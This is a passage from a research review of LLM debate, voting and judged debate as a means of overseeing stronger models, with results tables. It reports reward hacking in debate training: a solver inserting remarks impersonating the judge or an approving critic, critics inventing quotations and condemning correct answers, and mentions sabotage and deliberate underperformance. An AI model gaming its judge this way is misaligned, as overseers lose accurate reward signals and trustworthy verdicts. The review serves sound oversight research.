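Voting still does better than debate, even though the comparison favours debate by using the best of its nine versions, chosen after the results were known. Longer debates did worse. When all the Qwen agents read one another's answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

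For Qwen, however, the whole gap comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the debate version with the best overall score got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that version averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. Debate was ahead on medicine and on one of the common-sense tests. For Llama, voting was still about two points ahead with arithmetic excluded. The results fit the martingale theorem, under which discussion leaves average accuracy unchanged, except in Qwen's arithmetic debates, where discussion substantially lowered accuracy.

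Debate's apparent gains often disappear when it is compared with voting among independent answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. A vote among nine independent answers, which requires generating about the same amount of text, did equally well on two of the benchmarks and 2.3 points better on the third. The debates also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because the agents kept rereading one another's responses. Both debate and voting corrected more answers than they spoiled. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses that nearly cancel out.

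A developer might therefore use debate only on questions where it could help. Yoa and colleagues tested their system, in which a leader consults other agents only when it is unsure. On 500 competition maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 80.0% right alone, 74.8% after ordinary debate, 86.4% with a vote among seven answers and 87.2% with the selective system. The selective system solved four more problems than voting did, but it used about a fifth as many tokens.

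Stronger models may benefit more from discussion. The same researchers found that GPT-4.1-mini scored 86.4% on the hardest maths problems after ordinary debate and 84.7% by voting. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that in legal reasoning, models with 30 billion parameters or more generally did better when they had to negotiate a shared conclusion, while 8-billion-parameter models did better by voting. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was wrong. But size evidently isn't the only factor, since Choi and colleagues found no advantage for debate with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 94.0% on school maths after debate and 94.3% by voting.

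### Mixed groups and stated confidence

Copies of one model share most of their errors, so different models might have more to learn from one another. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. The models answered alone, discussed the question in short messages until they agreed, and in most experiments answered alone again.

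One task was to estimate the number of disks in a photographed jar. The estimates that groups of three models agreed on after discussion had an average squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the plain average of their first estimates. Seeing one another's numbers without discussion helped less. When the groups were three copies of one model, discussion was no more accurate than averaging, both in this task and in one about reviewing papers.

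The groups also forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup, without access to news. Discussion improved the Brier score in 31 cases, and the combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from a betting market's. Sharpening could account for some of this. The market's favourites won 35 of the 44, so raising the forecast for every favourite from 65% to 75% would have improved the Brier score from 0.184 to 0.165 without any more knowledge of the teams. The jar estimates are better evidence of real correction, because they involve no probabilities to sharpen.

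The same caution applies to a third task, in which the models rated how likely an AI agent was to be secretly sabotaging its work. The reported improvement covers only the 25 cases with real sabotage, where any general rise in suspicion improves the score. But discussion did not cause false alarms. The highest average rating for a harmless case was 2.7 out of 10 before discussion and 2.8 after.

Mixing models hurts performance when one of them is much better than the others. Google's model alone beat the mixed groups on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's did on the paper reviews. But Google's model was the worst of the three at spotting sabotage, so nobody could have picked one model in advance that would be best at every task. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) likewise found that mixed groups rarely did much better than the best group of identical models.

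*Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested juries of three copies of a model on judging whether a piece of reasoning was sound. After deliberating, the juries scored 12 to 13 points higher than the best single copy. Because this compares a jury with one juror, the gain could include whatever the three copies would have gained by voting, so the result may not contradict the finding that copies gain nothing from debate.

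Zhu and colleagues sought variety within a single model by selecting dissimilar starting answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, this meant at least one agent began with the right answer in 91% of debates, up from 79%. Accuracy averaged 73.8% over eight test scores, compared with 69.1% for ordinary debate and 72.6% for a vote. Some of the small lead over voting may come from extra answers, since the diverse start drew on ten and the vote on five. In ordinary debates, the variety of the first answers explained less than 1% of the differences in how much debate helped.

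Adding their confidence training raised the average further, to 75.1%. The answer key used in that training could have helped by itself, so Zhu and colleagues also trained other agents to pick the best answer without confidence scores. These reached 73.1%, so confidence seems to have added about two points. The trained agents also beat voting on two science exams outside their training, by 2.6 points on the harder one and 1.0 on the easier. Both exams are multiple-choice, like most of the training material, so they provide little evidence on whether the skill would carry over to open questions.

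## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge find the truth

The formal case for judged debate assumes ideal debaters and a judge who gets the last step right. Experiments test whether human or AI judges decide more accurately after hearing real debaters. These debaters usually defend answers that researchers assigned to them.

### The basic experiment

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a design that later researchers adapted. A judge gets a hard question about a science-fiction story, with two possible answers, but can't read the story. Two debaters who have read it each defend one answer. They can show the judge short passages, which the software marks as genuine quotations. After each round, the judge gives each answer a probability, then either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty to hear more.

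The score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to the right answer, so it is 0 for 100%, −0.15 for 90%, −1 for 50% and −3.3 for 10%. Compared with answering 50%, an undecided judge who claims to be 90% sure gains 0.85 points if the guess is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong, so honest probabilities score best on average.

Researchers compare debate with two alternatives. In the first, the judge answers without help, which shows what the judge already knew or could guess. In the second, called consultancy, a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50% of the time, whereas a debate always includes someone defending the right answer. Michael and colleagues chose it to imitate the worst case of training on human feedback, where people can't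 tell true answers from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy, although a real chatbot isn't wrong half the time by design.

### Early results and the hidden text

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people debate for one or two turns, and neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues recruited mostly experienced student debaters and let the debates run longer. Their judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which one person argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

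Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question.

| Help for the judge | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This supports the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least when debaters can support a refutation with a verified quotation.

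*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the gain depended on the hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions from nine sets, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate beat consultancy overall, with or without a hidden text. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge also did better after debate than when answering directly. Giving the judge the article worked better still.

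On maths, science and logic questions where no text was hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without debate, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Much of the earlier gain therefore came from debaters passing on facts. It is harder to help a judge who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning, and that situation is probably more common when people supervise very capable models.

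### Judges who already hold a view

Because the stories were fictional, the judges also had no existing opinions to defend. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The 68 judges were evenly split between people with mainstream views on the disease and sceptics. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated using scientific sources, or a single copy acted as consultant, and the judges could ask questions.

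| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues write that debate helped mainstream judges most, because their final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. But debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gaps differ because consultancy misled the mainstream judges. Of those who started with the right answer and heard the consultant argue for the wrong one, only 39.5% still had the right answer at the end.

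The judges' confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Always saying "fifty-fifty" would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

There were 448 sessions of each kind, but each judge assessed several claims, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 448 separate judges. An analysis that accounted for this found no significant difference between the two belief groups in how much debate outperformed consultancy.

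GPT-4o also served as a judge. When it and the debaters were given the background and beliefs of one of the human judges, it was right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 69.8% without such a persona. GPT-4o had probably learned a good deal about COVID-19 in training, so its final accuracy doesn't show how much it learned from the debates.

### Corrections in both directions

Carro and colleagues ran the most informative test so far of whether debate makes people's beliefs more accurate or only changes them. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computing. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general belief, for instance that people have or have not built aircraft that fly reliably faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers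 of participants who chose the true and the false belief about equal, so debate could correct some judges and mislead others.

The participant then chose between two more specific statements. In this example, the true statement was that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The participant either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy as a consultant, then answered again.

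| Condition | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 judges | 4 judges |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 judges | 18 judges |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 judges | 11 judges |

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Of the 54 judges who started with the wrong answer, 35% changed it, compared with 11% of the 38 who started with the right one. Random switching would also have raised accuracy, because it began below 50%, but the two rates would have been similar. In consultancy the rates were 41% and 44%, as expected if judges followed the consultant whether or not it was right. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

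The experiment shows that debate helped these judges, but not that it made them reliable. After the debate, 53 of their 92 answers were correct, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Among judges who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement. Confidence helped to identify the better judgments, since accuracy in the pooled debate data was 61% overall but 74% among judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate.

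The experiment in the third row of the table tested whether judges learned something about the topic or only about the statement under debate. For example, a judge who read the debate on the 1970s policy might then answer a question about a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because final accuracy was almost the same as in the main experiment. But the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the margin of error on the comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the benefit may have carried over fully or not at all.

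The topics may have favoured debate. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, outside experts did not check them, and the questions required knowledge of facts rather than long reasoning. The researchers also required each debater to argue in line with the matching general belief. In the example, the debater defending the false statement therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic airliners existed, and its opponent could cite Concorde. A dishonest debater free to tell a smaller lie might have been harder to refute.

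### AI judges of the same debates

AI judges did not benefit consistently from these debates.

| Judge, with no instructed belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
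| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 74.4% | 62.8% | No |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 68.2% | 58.6% | No |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. The small models had more room to improve, but they tended to favour whichever side spoke first. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, which stops this bias from favouring either side on average but doesn't make the judge any better at following the arguments.

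To create AI judges with false beliefs, the researchers instructed some copies of each model to hold the true general belief and others to hold the false one. Debate made GPT-5.2's judgments more extreme but not noticeably more accurate overall. It raised the accuracy of copies with the true belief from 86.4% to 99.5% and lowered that of copies with the false belief from 16.7% to 5.6%, so the average rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%. This looks like entrenchment, although stated confidence fell slightly in both groups.

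Other models reacted differently. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro copies with the false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Each judge had instructions to stay true to its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of the differences may therefore come from how each model balanced these two instructions, and debate could have a different effect on a false belief learned in training.

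### Panels of judges

A panel might correct the mistakes of individual judges. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate, then worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The accuracies after the debate were the highest in the human experiments, but most of the gain came from the debate. Individual judges were right about 61% of the time after debates, so voting added between one and four points.

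In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate with each other for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Copies of a language model also often become more confident but no more accurate when they discuss a question.

The AI panels had three or seven members, divided as evenly as possible between those with true general beliefs and those with false ones. In uniform panels, every member was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Diverse panels drew on five models and gave each member a demographic persona. In the uniform panels, neither voting nor adding members significantly improved accuracy, which fits the jury theorem because the members shared their errors by design.

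Requiring three uniform judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for much of the drop.

The researchers also looked at members who were in the minority after the debate. They compared how often judges with the true general belief gave up a right answer during discussion with how often judges with the false belief adopted a right one.

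| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 uniform judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 uniform judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones. In the three-judge uniform panels, this happened even though the correct minorities were more confident. In diverse panels, incorrect minorities gave way more often. Among seven-member panels, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in diverse panels and lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in uniform ones.

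Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when the judges are alike, or that judges instructed to believe something false hold on to it more firmly. The second explanation could also help explain the reversal, because members of diverse panels followed the false instruction less closely from the start and so had less to give up. The pattern in uniform panels could also be due to chance, since the test for three judges was not significant after correction. The contrast between uniform and diverse panels was significant only with seven members. Members of the diverse panels differed in both model and persona, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

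### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when debate will help an AI judge that can already see all the relevant information. One model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, says whether it agrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Neither the solver nor the critic has to defend an answer it rejects, so consultancy here is the same debate without the critic.

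The judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 75 of 100 programs work and the judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 75% but its macro-F1 is 43%.

| Debater and judge | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked the claims itself, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
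| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

The first condition is that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge, so the judge had nothing to learn from it. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because all five debaters were.

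The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims. If the critic claims that a program crashes when its input is an empty list, the judge can check by working through the program with that input. Some judges instead summarise the debate, noting that the solver is confident and the critic has concerns, and then pick whichever sounds better. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the sampled correct verdicts when it saw only the solver's argument, but in 31% when it also saw a critic's.

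The conditions are a promising hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish them as a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The three successful pairs were also the most capable.

In those three pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and verdicts with and without the later rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant did not help judges as much as adding a critic, so the benefit there didn't come merely from more computation.

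### Correcting the judge or the debaters

These experiments could improve only the judges' beliefs, because nobody trained the debaters on the verdicts. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports an experiment that also changes the advisers' answers. On expert-level questions with no hidden text, weak AI judges were right 49.2% of the time after a standard debate and 62.1% of the time when the two advisers instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could adopt each other's answer. This procedure is closer to multi-agent debate with a judge added at the end, so the judge can repeat errors that the advisers share.

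If a developer plans to train a model on a judge's verdicts, the cases where the model itself believes the wrong answer matter most. Kenton and colleagues tested these cases by letting the model choose which side to defend. In consultancy, where no opponent argues against the model, weak judges were about as likely to accept its choice when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent did argue against it, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

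Suppose a model chooses the right answer on 84% of questions, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did on the tasks without a hidden text. If the judge accepts 90% of both its right and its wrong choices, 84% of the accepted answers are right, and the developer learns nothing from the verdicts beyond what the model's choices already showed. Training on those verdicts would mostly reinforce what the model already believed. If an opponent's arguments lead the judge to accept 80% of the right choices but only 50% of the wrong ones, about 89% of the accepted answers are right, and the verdicts contain some information that could correct the model's beliefs.

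## Experiments that use debate as a training signal

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts makes them more likely to use the kinds of arguments that won, whether those arguments won because they were right or because the judge has a weakness. Debaters can increasingly exploit such weaknesses when a developer trains them for thousands of rounds against the same judge, which can't happen in experiments with fixed debaters.

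### Training debaters to win

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training language models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. An attempt at the AI company Anthropic a year earlier had produced no significant increase in accuracy. The 2024 experiment used the design in which two debaters defend assigned answers about a story that the judge can't read. Both debaters were copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had first trained on people's verdicts to improve its calibration.

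They turned debates into training data in four steps:

1. At each of its turns, the debater wrote two alternative speeches.
2. A program continued the debate from each speech to the end.
3. The judge gave a probability that the debater's side was right. The average over the continuations became the speech's reward.
4. A version of DPO made the better speech more probable, aiming for a stronger preference when the two rewards were further apart.

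Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. It also raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points on 433 questions outside the training set. The researchers trained consultants, which argue without an opponent, in the same way. After training, the judge accepted the consultants' answers 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy did not improve.

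Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. Trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The consultants had also partly learned the quirks of one judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those from the original judge, but the consultants' at only 0.51.

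Rebuttals contributed little, however. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Single-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, worked as well as two-turn debates. The judge therefore benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both sides, whereas the theory of judged debate relies on one debater exposing the other's lies.

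### A model that solves and criticises

Arnesen and colleagues' debaters defended assigned answers, so the training could not correct what the debaters believed. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model both solved maths problems and criticised the solutions, and as the solver it chose its own answers. The model was of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge's votes determined how the solver and the critic shared the reward. Each role supplied roughly half of every training batch, and both halves updated the same network.

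After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. Since nobody uses the critic's arguments afterwards, Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solutions improve.

They compared this method both with the same training without a critic and with training on the true answers. In the two runs with a judge, they used the true answers only for measurement. The judge solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

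To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 60 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, the correlation is 0.52. If the judge later in training approves 69 of the right solutions and 28 of the wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.97 but the correlation falls to 0.14, so a high reward is now only weak evidence that a solution is right.

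In the run without a critic, reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy rose more slowly and then stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
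| True answers | 77.3% |

Training with true answers beat training with the judge alone by 4.7 points, and adding the critic to the judge gained 2.1 points. The critic therefore recovered 45% of the gap, a measure that Kenton and colleagues call the performance gap recovered. This percentage is rather uncertain because it depends on a single run with true answers. If that run's peak were really 75.9%, the lower end of its reported interval, the critic would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The interval is probably too narrow, since the calculation treated multiple solutions to the same problem as independent.

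For a developer without an answer key, the stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because the developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't tell when to stop the run that has no critic.

### Tricks that work on every problem

Without a critic, the solver learned to include remarks in its solutions written as if they came from the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks when the run was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

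The rewards that the solver earned from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than the rewards for true answers did. Persuasion may have carried over better because, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a remark that impersonates the judge can work on any problem, whereas a method for counting triangles helps only with some. If the judge's weaknesses are that consistent, the resulting errors lean in the same direction, and larger batches would not cancel them, as in Wilson and colleagues' analysis of majority voting.

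With a critic present, the solver mostly avoided these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps, which the judge often found convincing, and to complain about ambiguous wording, which seldom won a majority of the votes. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because every vote for the solver lowered its reward.

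Part of debate's stability could come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and trained the solver on only half of each batch, so it had less opportunity to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. Slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak. Also, in matches between earlier and later versions, the critic showed clear progress only in about the first 25% of training and the solver only in about the first 40%. But a run without a critic at the same reduced rate would show how much of the stability comes from debate itself.

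It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that stayed fixed did no better than having no critic. Results from Gould and colleagues suggest that a fixed critic can help. They imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions and keeping the one the judge rated highest. On ten coding questions, this selection lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but not when a critic took part. Selecting the most successful critiques as well added no significant gain. Ten questions are too few to be conclusive, and selecting among a model's existing outputs can't reveal tricks that the model would learn only through long training.

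### Weaker judges and longer critiques

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The solver hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver respond to the critic slowed it further. With both, accuracy was almost as high as with the normal judge and a critic alone. The solver's response to the critic didn't help the normal judge, probably because the critic had already kept that judge's verdicts stable.

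In debates before the weak judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with capital letters and accusations. Longer debates helped the weak judge reach better verdicts even though neither side had become more honest.

Debate training failed when there was no limit on the length of the critic's objections. The critic wrote longer and longer objections, the judge favoured them for their length, and the critic won on almost every problem, so accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though the critic sometimes dominated at 150. Such limits are a crude remedy, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. They also require a developer to know which of the judge's weaknesses to guard against.

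A further test suggests that the difficulty lies partly with the judge. The researchers trained two critics using true answers as the reward, one to classify solutions as right or wrong and the other to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The first learned to classify fairly well, but the second improved only slowly. A model can therefore have an accurate belief about a solution and still struggle to convince a judge whose verdicts are noisy or hard to change.

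The researchers also told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak with or without a critic, so the rewards evidently overrode the instruction. This is a mild test, because the solver could still work out the right answer and only had to stop hiding it. A solver that sincerely believed a wrong answer would not have a correct one to return to.

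### An experiment in which the judge got worse

At about the same time, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved problems from the MATH collection and criticised the solutions, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters acted as judge. Accuracy rose more than it did in training without a critic, but less than it did in training with the true answers. The judge's verdicts got worse, however. It rejected a growing share of correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, even correct ones. When the critic spoke twice, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then call it incorrect in its final statement.

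Accuracy can rise under such a judge because the training compares several solutions to the same problem and favours those that receive more reward than average. Suppose the judge first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks lower these figures to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but it still accepts them more often than wrong ones, so training still favours them. The signal is weaker because the difference has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 15, and learning would stop if the difference disappeared.

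Elasky and colleagues point out that approving a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. The judge approved too many wrong solutions in Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic, and rejected too many right ones in Wells and colleagues' debates. This helps explain how accuracy could fall in the first experiment and rise in the second, although both judges got worse.

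The disagreement about debate itself may come from differences in the set-up:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave clear room for improvement | Mostly within the model's ability before training |
| Hidden reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
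| Last word | Critic, except in debates with a rebuttal | Critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems, and think Wells and colleagues had to restrict the model's reasoning because it could already solve most of them. The length of the critiques seems at least as important, since the critic also overwhelmed the judge when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit. The weak judge can't be the whole explanation, because the critic developed the same habit, only more slowly, when Wells and colleagues used the Qwen3 model itself as judge. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation either, because the critic also had it in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment.

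No experiment has varied these features one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' published curves come from a single random seed. An easy test would be to repeat their runs with a 100-word limit. If the judge then stayed accurate, both experiments would support the claim that debate training works only when something restrains the critic.

More elaborate rules may still require such trial and error. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in the prover–estimator protocol on long-text tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

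### Training on a consensus

A developer can avoid a hackable judge by training on multi-agent debates, which have no judge. The developer then needs another way to decide which answers to reward, and the simplest is to reward the answer that most agents give at the end.

*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used this consensus as the training target. Several agents debated a question until they agreed or ran out of rounds. A single model then trained on the result, earning two points for an answer that matched the consensus and up to one more for correct formatting and brevity. The trained model replaced its earlier version among the debaters, and the cycle repeated. The table gives accuracy for three of the six models on GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems with tricky variations.

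| Model | Alone, before training | Three agents after debate | Alone, after one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 42.0% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 68.6% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 55.6% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

The average gain across the six models was 8.9 points, and each trained model did better alone than the three agents had done in debate. A second cycle added little and often lowered accuracy. The smallest model lost 2.8 points on GSM-Plus. Sampling less randomly during the second cycle kept this model closer to its earlier version and reduced the losses.

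It's hard to tell how much the debates contributed. Training on every question worked better than training only on the questions the agents had debated, by an average of 4.4 points across three models. On the other questions, the agents had agreed immediately, so the label was just a unanimous vote. Using every question also provided more training examples, which may account for some of the difference. A comparison with majority-vote labels for the same questions would show what the debates added.

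The quality of a consensus also depends on why agents change their answers. Srivastava and colleagues found that agents often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one that another agent stated confidently. They then let an agent switch only if it gave a new step of reasoning, which cut the rate of these right-to-wrong switches on GSM-Plus from 28% to 13%. The switches that remain can still put wrong answers into the training data.

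In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) also trained on the consensus, but they used the minority's answers too. Three copies of a model debated for two rounds, and the model was then trained to prefer the majority's reasoning to the minority's. The accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, answering MATH problems alone, rose from 22.9% to 46.0%. Training it only to imitate the majority's reasoning left it at 23.2%. Answers were cut off at 256 tokens, so the model may partly have learned to finish in time, though Samanta and colleagues report that improvements persisted without the limit.

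They describe majority-vote training as a special case of their method with only one round of debate, and they aim to make the model's answers more consistent. Both methods therefore strengthen whatever answer the group reaches by the end of a debate. The methods can correct the model's initial leaning only if the debate has already done so.

Debate sometimes improves the labels a model trains on. In the experiment where three copies of one model discussed multiple-choice questions, training on the outcomes instead of the initial votes would have given a developer 553 more right labels. But the model would also have learned 251 wrong answers in place of right ones, along with every mistake the discussion failed to correct. When all the agents make the same mistake, no dissenting answer earns a reward, and training makes them even less likely to disagree in the next debate.

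### Training on known answers

Liu and colleagues avoided this risk by using known answers as the training target. Their model samples eight solutions to a maths problem. In the version that worked best, the model then receives one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common answer, in random order, and writes a new solution. The reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

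Suppose five of the eight samples give the answer 12, three give 15, and 15 is correct. A consensus target would reward 12, but Liu and colleagues reward 15, so the model learns to find the flaw in its own most common reasoning. They used this reward to try to create the drift toward the truth that their theory requires.

The baseline for this result is the same models trained on correct answers without debates. The table gives averages over four sets of maths problems, with five copies of each model.

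| Model and training | Vote before debate | Vote after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 32.8% | 33.6% |
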